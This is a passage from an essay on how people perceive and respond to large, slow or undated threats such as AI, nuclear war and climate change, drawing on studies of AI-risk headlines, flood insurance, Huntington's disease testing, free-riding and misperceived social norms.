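Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three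 sets would have the same tone.

Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first and 0.12 in the third, though the second rise could be chance.

One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this result was borderline after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero. Participants in that experiment thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

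So five alarming headlines don't reduce people's concern about bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly. Governments and newspapers have to choose, because an hour of a minister's time or a front page can go to only one subject. The critics may therefore still be right about officials and editors, even though they seem wrong about ordinary readers.

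The voters who expected AI to cause extinction but ranked other issues above it could name only two issues, so their answers don't show that inflation had made them worry less about AI.

### Insurance bought after the flood

Sensible people would give their attention to the largest dangers they could do something about, but American homeowners' decisions about flood insurance suggest that people often give it to whatever happened most recently.

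Floods are a good test because homeowners can look up detailed risk maps, and most places have decades of flood records. Standard home insurance doesn't cover floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which barely changes after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared how many people held policies in communities across the country from 1990 to 2007.

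The number of policies per person was 8% higher in the year of a flood than in the year before it, and 9% higher the year after. It then slowly declined, and after nine years no effect was detectable. When another flood came, the same rise and fall followed.

A new flood adds very little to what the records already show. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. Someone who uses the whole record puts the risk at 10% a year, and a sixth flood raises that only to about 12%. Someone who looks back just ten years, and finds one flood, also starts at 10%. But the next flood doubles their estimate to 20%, and it drops again once the floods are more than ten years old. Gallagher couldn't reproduce the observed pattern by simulating homeowners who used the full record since 1958. The simulation fitted much better when homeowners gave recent floods more weight than older ones.

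Television also had an effect. Local stations ran three times as many flood stories when there was a major flood in their area, and unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded communities did. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, so viewers don't seem to have considered whether the news was relevant to their own homes.

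Forgetting may not be the whole explanation, because new residents might not know about a flood that happened before they arrived. Insurance did fall back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties where many people moved in each year didn't react more strongly to floods. Either way, homeowners were not using records that were open to all of them.

It isn't obvious how many of these homeowners should have had flood insurance. Most pay 30–40% more than their expected damage, so a household could reasonably never buy a policy if it has good savings, or always have one if it is cautious. It is harder to justify buying a policy after a flood and dropping it a few years later, when neither the price nor the risk has changed. Gallagher suggests that multi-year policies or automatic renewal would probably leave homeowners better off, because they would stay insured after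 their attention faded.

Someone alarmed by news about AI can do the same by starting monthly savings payments that week, instead of resolving to stay alarmed. But no earlier occurrence can remind people of a harm that happens only once, such as extinction.

### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Some dangers grow without any single event to notice. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how long strange weather keeps seeming strange to people. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how far the temperature departed from its 1980s average for that time of year.

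People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season. But after a county had had several unusually cold years, people commented less on another one, and after about five in a row they no longer remarked on the cold. For humid heat the effect seemed to wear off even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. People's idea of normal weather came mostly from the weather two to eight years earlier.

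People who stopped commenting on extreme temperatures don't seem to have learned to cope with them. The researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made them more negative after five to ten years, long after the comments had stopped.

People can miss a change of any size if their sense of normal shifts along with it. Suppose a place warms by 0.04°C a year and people's sense of normal lags four years behind. The weather will then always seem 0.16°C too warm, whether the warming has lasted ten years or a hundred. Moore and colleagues made a similar calculation from climate projections for this century, assuming high emissions, and found that about a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected to people whose sense of normal keeps shifting.

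None of this proves that people who stop talking about a change deny it. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes, people form their beliefs about the climate from many sources, including their politics, and the study didn't measure those beliefs. The idea that the same thing happens with AI is only a guess, but someone who compares each new system with last year's could easily miss how far the technology has come in ten years.

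Presenting information differently can help people notice a slow change. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes an experiment in which some participants saw a graph of a town's temperatures, while others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The trends in the two displays were equally strong. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, and even thought its temperature had changed more, than people who saw the temperatures themselves. Real data from lakes gave the same result. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports experiments with 799 people and a moderate average difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

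A plausible reason is that people notice an abrupt change when a run of frozen winters gives way to a run of open water, while a slope looks like more of the same. That makes the lake record more striking but not necessarily more accurate, since both groups saw equally strong trends. The bookkeeper's triggers work in a similar way. "Has my employer bought the software?" has a yes-or-no answer, so she can't get used to the change gradually.

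### Several dangers, all of which must be survived

Most people who worry about one threat to humanity could worry about several, so they have to decide how to divide their effort. With ordinary losses, it is sensible to spend money where it prevents the most harm. Threats to everyone's survival need a different rule, because escaping one is worth little if another kills you.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, start from the fact that the chance of surviving several independent dangers is the product of the chances of surviving each. Suppose the chances of surviving two such dangers are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% instead of 3.2%.

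For example, suppose someone is dividing a budget between two dangers, with a 30% chance of surviving one and a 45% chance of surviving the other. Spending the whole budget on either danger would raise the chance of surviving it by 30 percentage points, and spending part of the budget would raise it proportionally.

| Share of budget on the first danger | Chance of surviving the first | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
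|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 60% | 27.0% |
| 75% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 27.6% |
| 100% | 60% | 45% | 27.0% |

The two separate chances add up to 105% in every row, so someone who adds them would think the split didn't matter. The best split makes them equal, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are the same. When money reduces one danger more easily than the other, the rule uses the ratio of each danger's survival chance to the improvement that the whole budget would buy. If the ratios are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the first danger should get a share of

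$$\frac{1+c_2-c_1}{2}$$

or everything or nothing if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Here $c_1$ is 1 and $c_2$ is 1.5, which gives 75%.

The multiplication matters most when the dangers are large. Reducing one danger by a percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by one point times the chance of surviving the other. If the chances of survival are 90% and 95%, a point off the first danger is worth only about 6% more than a point off the second, and the ordinary rule works almost perfectly. So someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has little reason to stop caring about nuclear war because AI might kill everyone anyway. That risk reduces the value of preventing a nuclear war by only a tenth. At a 90% chance, it would reduce it by nine-tenths.

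Elga and colleagues asked Americans to imagine directing an organisation that reduces such risks and to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers in each of six tasks. The 783 people included in the analysis of the first experiment spread the money too evenly. Their allocations averaged 1.03 on a measure of evenness that has a maximum of about 1.10 for three dangers, while the best allocations averaged 0.83.

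They were fairly good at favouring dangers that money could easily reduce, but much worse at favouring those they were least likely to survive. In a simple model of their choices, they gave the ease of reducing a danger about four-fifths of the weight it should have had, and gave the chance of surviving it only about a quarter.

In a second experiment, describing the same tasks in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't improve the answers of 797 new participants. Another group also saw how many times the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which is close to the quantity the best rule depends on. Of that group, 59% failed a question that checked whether they were following the task, compared with about 34% in the other groups. The 492 who passed did no better than anyone else.

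The participants were members of the public spending imaginary money, and officials might do better. Real spending usually brings smaller returns as it grows, which is a reason to spread it more evenly than the formula suggests. Elga and colleagues propose showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall chance of disaster, so they don't have to do the multiplication in their heads.

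## Why do some people avoid learning about a threat to themselves?

The bookkeeper who checks on her job prospects only in August would gladly learn more if it took no effort, but other people would still refuse the information. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that the results left out one gene associated with Alzheimer's disease (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*).

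*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews the research on such refusals. Its definition of active avoidance covers only people who know the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free. In one experiment it describes, people could learn whether they had either of two incurable herpes viruses. To avoid finding out, 5% gave up $10 for the first virus and 16% did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants thought more serious.

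### Dread costs something now

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress people feel now when they think about the future. A holiday in July can make June more pleasant, and a painful operation can spoil the month before it. Bad news can therefore leave people worse off even when it doesn't change what happens to them. If only outcomes mattered, free information could never do this, because people could always ignore it.

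Dread of a threat with no known date can also last for decades. If the harm has a 5% chance of happening each year, someone who dreads it throughout will suffer for 20 years, on average, before it happens.

### How much self-deception pays?

People might reduce this suffering by believing the danger is smaller than it is. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models the benefits and harms of such beliefs. People in the model enjoy a hopeful belief but must also act on it, so someone who expects to be rich tomorrow saves too little today. The best belief is the one that gives the highest average wellbeing over the person's life, counting both the comfort and the bad decisions.

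Suppose an illustrator has a 40% chance of losing his work to software within ten years. Each percentage point of risk that he believes in costs him one unit of distress. If he believes in less than 40%, he also saves too little, and this costs him the square of the gap divided by 20. (The numbers are invented, but the shape follows the model.)

| Risk he believes in | Distress | Cost of worse decisions | Total cost |
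|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the truth) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 35% | 35 | 1.25 | 36.25 |
| 30% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 0% | 0 | 80 | 80 |

He does best by believing the risk is 30%. Believing it is 20% leaves him no better off than facing the truth, and denying it entirely doubles his loss.

A little self-deception is worthwhile because a slightly wrong plan is almost as good as the best one. If the best amount to save is 300 a month, saving 290 makes very little difference. Yet underestimating the chance of a threat by even one percentage point brings some comfort. Each further point adds the same amount of comfort, while the harm from bad decisions grows much faster.

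The best amount of self-deception depends on how much the truth would help someone make decisions. If bad decisions did the illustrator four times as much harm, his best belief would be 37.5%, and believing anything below 35% would be worse for him than believing the truth. If nothing he did could make a difference, total denial would be best.

Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that the mind picks beliefs without the person noticing, perhaps by starting with a hopeful view and correcting it through harder thought when a lot is at stake. The model therefore does little to justify any particular person's optimism. If the illustrator knew the true risk, he could hardly believe in a lower one, and if he doesn't know it, he can't tell whether he has deceived himself by 10 points or by 30. The evidence that people lean towards hopeful beliefs about harm is also disputed, as the argument over optimism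 bias showed.

### A test that few people take

Huntington's disease is probably the closest real case to a threat to oneself that is likely but has no known date. It gradually destroys a person's control of movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually develops the disease. Since 1993, a blood test has shown for certain whether a person carries it.

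In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey analysed records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a parent or other close relative with Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it. Over about ten years, roughly 7% took the test, and about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease. These figures may understate uptake because the study left out people who had already been tested, but other estimates of lifetime uptake are also low, at 5–10%.

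The price doesn't seem to have deterred many people. The laboratory fee was $200–300, and the total was perhaps twice that with the counselling most centres required. Only 20% of participants called the cost an important reason for not testing, and 8% the time it took, but 60% said they preferred living with uncertainty.

Many participants were also far too hopeful about their own risk. Clinicians examined them regularly but didn't tell them the results. Among untested people whose signs made clinicians more than 99% sure they had the disease, the average estimate of their own chance of carrying the mutation was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance. Some may have missed early signs that a trained examiner would notice. Oster and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found that people's estimates hardly rose as their signs got worse.

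Untested people also behaved as if they were healthy. The table shows how much more or less often people made certain changes in a year than those who were sure they didn't carry the mutation. The differences are in percentage points, adjusted for age, sex and education.

| Change during the year | Untested, no signs | Untested, strongest signs | Sure they carry the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | −0.7 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
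| Divorced (if married) | +0.8 | +0.7 | +4.3 |
| Major change in finances | +0.2 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| Change in recreation | −4.8 | +1.0 | +11.7 |
| Pregnancy, own or partner's (under 40) | +6.2 | +6.0 | +20.0 |
| All five together | −0.6 | +1.9 | +10.2 |

Someone with even odds of carrying the mutation might be expected to fall about halfway between the two certain groups, or 5 points above the non-carriers on all five changes together. Untested people with no signs were 0.6 points below them, with a standard error of 1.6. Even those with the strongest signs, who had more than a 90% chance of being carriers, differed clearly from non-carriers only in retiring more often. (The pregnancy figures come from a small sample and are very imprecise.)

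A person with accurate beliefs could also behave this way if, for example, retiring too early were much worse than retiring too late. At a 90% risk, it would have to be at least nine times worse. When Oster and colleagues asked 300 people from the general public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, the answers split evenly. This is weak evidence, since these people weren't at risk and weren't asked how much worse one mistake would be than the other. But a strong preference for retiring too late wouldn't explain why so many untested people underestimated their risk.

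Oster and colleagues explain the results with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Suppose an untested woman believes she is healthy and lives accordingly. If she isn't a carrier, the test changes nothing. If she is, it lets her plan properly, which is worth $\Omega$, but takes away the comfort of thinking herself healthy, which is worth $\delta$. With a chance $p$ of being a carrier, the test is worth

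$$p(\Omega-\delta)$$

to her, before its price. If $p$ is 0.5, $\Omega$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.6, the test is worth 0.1, where 1 is the value of being healthy. If comfort counted for nothing it would be worth 0.4. And if the comfort is worth more than the planning, she will refuse even a free test.

This also explains why people were much more willing to take the test once they had no hope left to lose. Although there was no cure, 30% of participants who acknowledged having symptoms had taken it, and in another study 75% of people who noticed symptoms went on to confirm the diagnosis.

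### Investors who don't look

People also avoid bad news that is much less frightening. *Financial Attention*, by Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, found that investors logged in to their accounts 9.5% less after the market fell. This looks like avoidance, though they may also have thought there was nothing worth doing.

In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) show that people avoid thinking about bad news even when they already know it. They emailed investors the recent performance of one of their own shares and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. Investors whose share had gained value were about 21% more likely to accept than those whose share had lost value. In a further experiment, doubling the payment made less difference than whether the share had gained or lost.

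Such avoidance can also affect other decisions. In the same researchers' records from a British share-dealing service, investors who had lost money on a recent purchase logged in less often and so traded less in their other shares.

### When is it harmless not to know?

Avoiding information that couldn't change a useful decision does little harm. Someone saving for a retirement 30 years away rarely needs to do anything after a bad week in the markets, and Columbia Business School suggests that not looking may help investors by keeping them from overreacting. But Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite research from Iceland which found that people could have avoided substantial penalty charges by checking their bank accounts more often. Avoiding an HIV test result does more harm still, because it can delay treatment that prolongs life and makes the person less likely to infect others.

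Huntington's disease falls between these cases. Someone who has finished having children and wouldn't change their plans loses little by not getting tested. A 25-year-old considering long, expensive training has more use for the result. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) found that people with a more limited life expectancy completed less education and job training.

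People seem more willing to learn about a threat when they could use the information. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 33–47% of people were willing to take a genetic test when no treatment existed, and 80–93% when one did. Offer and colleagues combined studies covering 564,497 people in 25 countries and found a similar pattern: about 40% avoided or were likely to avoid information about Huntington's disease, compared with 24% for diabetes, which is manageable. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, so the difference is only suggestive. The share who remain untested for Huntington's is much larger than 40%, because many people who say they would take a test never do.

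Offer and colleagues also found no correlation between how threatening people thought a disease was and how much they avoided information about it. People avoided information more when they felt overwhelmed by it, feared stigma or had little confidence in managing their own health. These correlations were modest, between 0.26 and 0.36 in size, and can't show which came first. Still, they fit the idea that people turn away from a threat more because they don't know what they would do about it than because it is large.

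This pattern has harmful exceptions. Women with worsening breast cancer symptoms wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are stable or fading, according to research that Golman and colleagues cite.

People may also overestimate how long bad news would make them unhappy. Golman and colleagues describe a study of patients whose bowel surgery left them with an external bag. Those whose operation was permanent became as happy as the general population within six months. Those who might later have it reversed started out slightly happier but became steadily more miserable. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but people plausibly adapt more easily to a permanent loss than to uncertainty.

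No test can show when a nuclear war or an AI takeover will come, so reading more about either offers no such relief. Avoiding these subjects is therefore fairly harmless for most people. Avoiding news about the automation of one's own job is harmful because workers can often do something about it, such as changing their training plans, as some did in Lergetporer and colleagues' study. A worker who finds the subject distressing could do as Watson did and avoid only the information she can't use, for example by asking a friend to follow the news and tell her when she has a decision to make.

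### Was the public numb?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s and found that many had stopped feeling much soon after the explosion, though they understood what was happening around them. He called this psychic numbing, and later argued that people who had never seen a nuclear explosion also numbed themselves to the danger of nuclear war so they could carry on with ordinary life. Denial is a different defence, in which a person refuses to accept that the danger exists.

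Denial doesn't seem to have been the usual response to nuclear weapons, since most Americans in Fiske's surveys rated the danger as high. Brunnermeier and Parker's model, taken literally, implies that people should have talked themselves out of the danger completely, because a private citizen could do almost nothing useful with the truth. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that reality may limit how far beliefs can stray, and decades of news about missiles would be such a limit. But denial does happen, as when some people with Huntington's disease kept denying the danger despite the signs in their own bodies.

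Numbing is harder to test because it concerns feelings. Respondents described nuclear war in general words, which might be a sign of numbing but might equally be how people talk about anything they have never seen. They also reported fear and terror when asked, which numb people shouldn't do. If a defender of the theory dismissed the terror as only words and took the calm as real numbness, no survey could ever count against the theory.

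People may have rarely thought about nuclear war because nothing in their day reminded them of it, and done little about it because they did not expect their actions to help. This explanation is simpler than numbing. It also more easily explains why the effect of the television film *The Day After* soon faded, and why the people who did act were more confident than others that acting would help.

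The simpler account doesn't explain why people thought about a nuclear attack so rarely. Some may have avoided the subject, as the investors avoided looking at their losing shares. Researchers could test this by offering people money to read about the effects of an attack for ten minutes. People who simply never think about it should accept, while people who are avoiding the subject should often refuse. If the herpes experiment is any guide, a minority would refuse.

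### Do people avoid news about AI?

Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 measures whether people avoid news about AI in particular. For news in general, *Bad News Overload?* (Richter, 2026) reports that 42% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries said they sometimes or often avoided it, up from 29% in 2017. But people avoid the news because of politics, boredom and distrust as well as fear, so this figure is weak evidence about whether they avoid news about AI.

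Distress doesn't always make people look away. The Journal's *Many Democrats are stressed out by the news* reports a poll in which many Democrats found the news stressful but kept following it. Most Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about AI, so the public doesn't seem determined to avoid learning about it.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines can't show whether people avoid learning about a threat, because the researchers assigned the headlines to participants. A better test would offer workers a free estimate of how much of their job can already be done by software, and count how many decline. That would measure the avoidance most likely to hurt them, since many of those workers could still retrain or save.

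## Is doing nothing reasonable when one person cannot change the outcome?

A worker who retrains keeps the whole benefit, but someone who campaigns against nuclear weapons shares any benefit with eight billion other people. The campaigner would also get the same benefit by staying home while others campaigned. Economists have argued since the 1950s that people in this position have good reason to learn little about the problem and do even less about it. Whether that makes doing nothing reasonable depends largely on how much a person cares about other people.

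### Voters who don't study

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to inform themselves. Suppose the better of two candidates would leave a voter $5,000 better off, and her vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which candidate is better is then worth at most a twentieth of a cent to her. Economists call her decision not to find out *rational ignorance*.

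The bookkeeper skips the daily news about AI because it can't change what she does before September. An evening's reading could easily change which candidate the voter chooses, but her vote would almost certainly not change who wins.

### Hume's meadow

The same difficulty applies to action, where it is called the free-rider problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it tends to arise when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a person loses more by contributing than they gain, and one person's choice hardly affects what others do.

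David Hume described the problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) developed the point that the problem gets worse as groups grow. Preventing a nuclear war or an AI takeover is an extreme case, since the group is all of humanity and nobody can protect only the people who helped.

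Olson also argued that small, tightly organised groups get more than their share of influence in a democracy. A company that stands to gain billions from building AI quickly has a strong reason to lobby, while a voter who wants development to slow down has almost none.

People weigh more than personal gains and losses. Many contribute because they want others to think well of them, or to think well of themselves, but experiments suggest that this motive weakens as groups grow. People also hate feeling like a "sucker" when others benefit without contributing, and this can stop them from contributing even when they would gain by it.

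The same problem arises when people must hold back from something instead of contributing to it. An AI company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on. Fear of being exploited in this way may also be why Americans in the 1980s wanted a nuclear freeze only if it was mutual, though they may simply have feared the Soviet Union.

### A tenth of a cent

Suppose a million people sign a petition for a treaty that would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by one in 10,000. The government will agree to the treaty once there are enough signatures, but nobody knows how many that is. If each signature has a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion.

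A signer who cares only about her own life might value it at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use to assess safety rules. Her signature would then be worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she is right not to sign if it takes more than a moment.

The same signature saves 0.8 lives on average, because one ten-billionth of eight billion is 0.8. Someone who valued every life at $10 million would think the signature was worth $8 million.

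Most people are somewhere between these two. Let $p$ be the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, $V$ the value a person puts on their own life, $N$ the number of other people, and $a$ the weight the person gives a stranger's life compared with their own. The effort is worth

$$pV(1+aN)$$

to them. The table applies this to an evening's campaigning that has the same tiny effect as the signature and costs the person $50 worth of free time.

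| Whose lives the person counts | What the evening achieves, in their eyes | When it is worth $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own | $0.001 | Only if the true effect is 50,000 times larger |
| Their own and ten loved ones' equally | $0.011 | Only if the true effect is about 4,500 times larger |
| Everyone's, and would pay $62.50 to save a stranger | $50 | Just breaks even |
| Everyone's, and would pay $1,000 to save a stranger | $800 | Even if the true effect is 16 times smaller |
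| Everyone's equally | $8 million | Even if the true effect is 160,000 times smaller |

Loving one's family barely changes the answer, because ten people are still very few. But very little concern for strangers is enough to change it. Someone who would pay $62.50 to save a stranger from certain death gives that stranger 1/160,000 of the weight they give themselves, which is sufficient. Many people who call themselves selfish would pay more.

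If the one-in-ten-billion figure is roughly correct, doing nothing can be right for a selfish person but wrong for someone who cares even slightly about others.

### Where did the one in ten billion come from?

I made that number up, and critics of this kind of reasoning would say everyone else makes theirs up too. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that all estimates of the risk of human extinction rest partly on invented numbers. Even for terrorism, records of more than 13,000 incidents over 50 years aren't good enough to settle how likely the worst cases are. An estimate of how much one person's evening would change such a risk is even less reliable.

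*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* adds a reason to expect the errors to be overestimates. Suppose someone makes rough estimates of several dangers and works on the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is probably too high, because a danger is less likely to rank first if its estimate is too low. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, favours dangers with poor evidence, such as AI-caused extinction, over better-studied ones such as asteroid strikes.

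These objections don't change the selfish person's conclusion, because acting would be worthwhile for her only if the true effect were far larger than the guess. They matter a great deal to someone who would pay $1,000 to save a stranger, because that person would no longer have a reason to act if the guess were 16 times too high. If the effect were 50,000 times smaller than the guess, the evening would be worthwhile only to someone who valued a stranger's life at least about a third as much as their own.

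It is even harder to know whether an effort helps at all. A campaign about the power of AI might frighten governments into regulating it or encourage them to race to build it. An action with a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount saves, on average, only a tenth as many lives as one certain to lower it (0.08 instead of 0.8). At even odds, it saves none on average. Someone who honestly can't tell whether a campaign would help has a much better excuse for staying out of it than someone who only thinks its effect would be small.

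### Handing over the wallet

Philosophers have a different worry, known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, so handing it over would save 1,000 lives on average. If you put the chance lower, he can promise more lives. A rule under which you would give your wallet to anyone who promised enough lives seems flawed.

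One remedy is to ignore any chance below some cut-off, such as one in ten billion, but this works badly for groups. Together, the million signers reduce the risk by one in 10,000. That is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying on the roads, which few people consider too small to justify wearing a seat belt. The petition saves 800,000 lives on average. If each signer ignores their own share because it is below the cut-off, nobody signs and those lives are lost.

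The signer's numbers also have a better basis than the mugger's. The signer's chance is small because a million people share a plausible combined effect, and the number of lives at stake is the number of people alive. The mugger makes up his number, and nothing supports his story.

This doesn't oblige anyone to gamble on a signature that almost certainly changes nothing. Someone may prefer to spend the same evening or the same money on help that is nearly certain to reach somebody. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a $50 gift saves a hundredth of a life on average. On the invented figure, the evening's campaigning would save 80 times as many lives on average, but it would save fewer than the gift if that figure is more than 80 times too high. A person who gives the $50 because its benefit is more certain has still acted on their concern for others.

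### Leaving it to the experts

Most people could defend leaving nuclear war or AI to specialists, just as they leave bridge inspections to engineers. A nurse who knows nothing about missiles probably does more good on her ward than at a protest. Fiske sees the active minority as useful too, because their activity and the news coverage it attracts keep everyone else aware of the issue.

This defence assumes that enough people are doing the job. That is a fair assumption for bridge inspection, because cities employ inspectors and taxpayers have to pay for them. But if everyone leaves a job to others and nobody pays for it, the job doesn't get done, which is the free-rider problem. An extra person also usually adds more to a group of a hundred than to a group of a million, so the case for leaving the work to others is weakest when few people are doing it. The nurse can meet most of this objection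 by giving some money to people whose work on the problem she trusts, or by voting for a candidate who would fund it.

### Who did act on nuclear war?

In the studies Fiske reviews, activists and survivalists both thought they could do something about nuclear war, but they had different things in mind.

| Group | Can citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
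| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Wrote to representatives, gave money to campaigns |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food and water, planned evacuations |
| Most people | No | No | Nothing |

The activists' opinions were only a little stronger than the average American's. They stood out because they thought about the subject often and believed citizens working together could make governments reduce the danger. Their mental pictures of war were also more concrete, with people screaming and miles of rubble. They tended to feel in control of their lives, took part in other politics, and felt that their family and friends supported their activism.

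Survivalists thought a war fairly likely but reported little worry. They held historical forces responsible for it and felt they had little influence over their own lives. Such people might still dig shelters, because a person can feel powerless over history and still know how to store water. The belief that matters is the one about the particular action.

These surveys can't show whether people join campaigns because they believe campaigns work or come to believe it after joining. *The Day After* is some evidence that thinking about a danger isn't enough to make people act. The film drew a lot of attention, but it didn't change people's belief in political action, and no flood of letters reached the White House or Congress. People did call antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

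Fiske argues that staying unworried and inactive is "not irrational" if people are right that their activism would achieve nothing. She warns against confusing the size of a disaster with anyone's chance of affecting it. This is correct for a selfish person. But someone who cares about strangers has to multiply the disaster's size by the chance of affecting it, and making "hardly any difference" to a threat to eight billion lives may be worth an evening. Her stronger point is that nobody really knows whether citizens' action reduces the danger, and that informed people disagree.

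A similar belief may be holding people back on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted advanced AI development to be slow and heavily regulated, even though people saw it as inevitable. Someone who thinks AI development is inevitable has little reason to write a letter about it, though that development could still be slower or safer.

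### Thinking you are the only one

People may also do nothing because they wrongly think that few others agree with them. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Each person keeps quiet and takes the others' silence as a sign that they don't mind.

In Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's classic 1993 studies, Princeton students said they were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of these studies, also reports that students who wrongly believed their views on a beer keg ban differed from their peers' were less willing to act on those views and felt more alienated from the university.

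Climate change is the best-measured case. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, and discuss the results with Evans (2024) in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. In 114 countries most people were willing, but in 110 most people thought the willing were a minority. According to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024), people guessed on average that 43% were willing, and the average guess was too low in every country.

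This matters because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they believe that others will too. It also changes the petition arithmetic, since a signature is worth more when there are enough other signers to bring the total near what the government wants. (A pure free rider would draw the opposite lesson and let the others get on with it.)

People guess that fewer others would give 1% of their income than say they would, and this may be partly a good forecast, because saying yes to a pollster is easier than giving the money. In Britain and the United States only 48% said yes, so people there who thought the willing were a minority were right. Still, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, found that Americans' beliefs about what others do and approve of predicted their donations to climate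 causes about as well as their moral values or patience did. In their experiment, correcting these beliefs made people more willing to act.

*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that 66–80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guess was that 37–43% did.

*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the subject of undated threats. In one national sample of 1,000 adults, support for 20 policies to protect future generations averaged about 80%. A second sample guessed that average support was about 41%. Those who cared most about distant generations guessed 52% and the rest guessed 39%, so people assumed that others were somewhat like themselves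 but still guessed far too low.

Someone with no idea how many people support a policy might well guess 50%, which would be a 30-point underestimate if 80% support it. Guesses of 41% are 39 points too low, so ignorance could explain about three-quarters of that gap, and the rest could be something more like pessimism.

In a further experiment with 796 people, those who saw the true figures reported average support of 5.03 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 among those who hadn't seen them. That is a modest effect on what people said minutes later, and Law and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone acted. They acknowledge that their descriptions of some policies were general or simplified, and that leaving out possible trade-offs may have affected support. None of the 20 policies was about AI.

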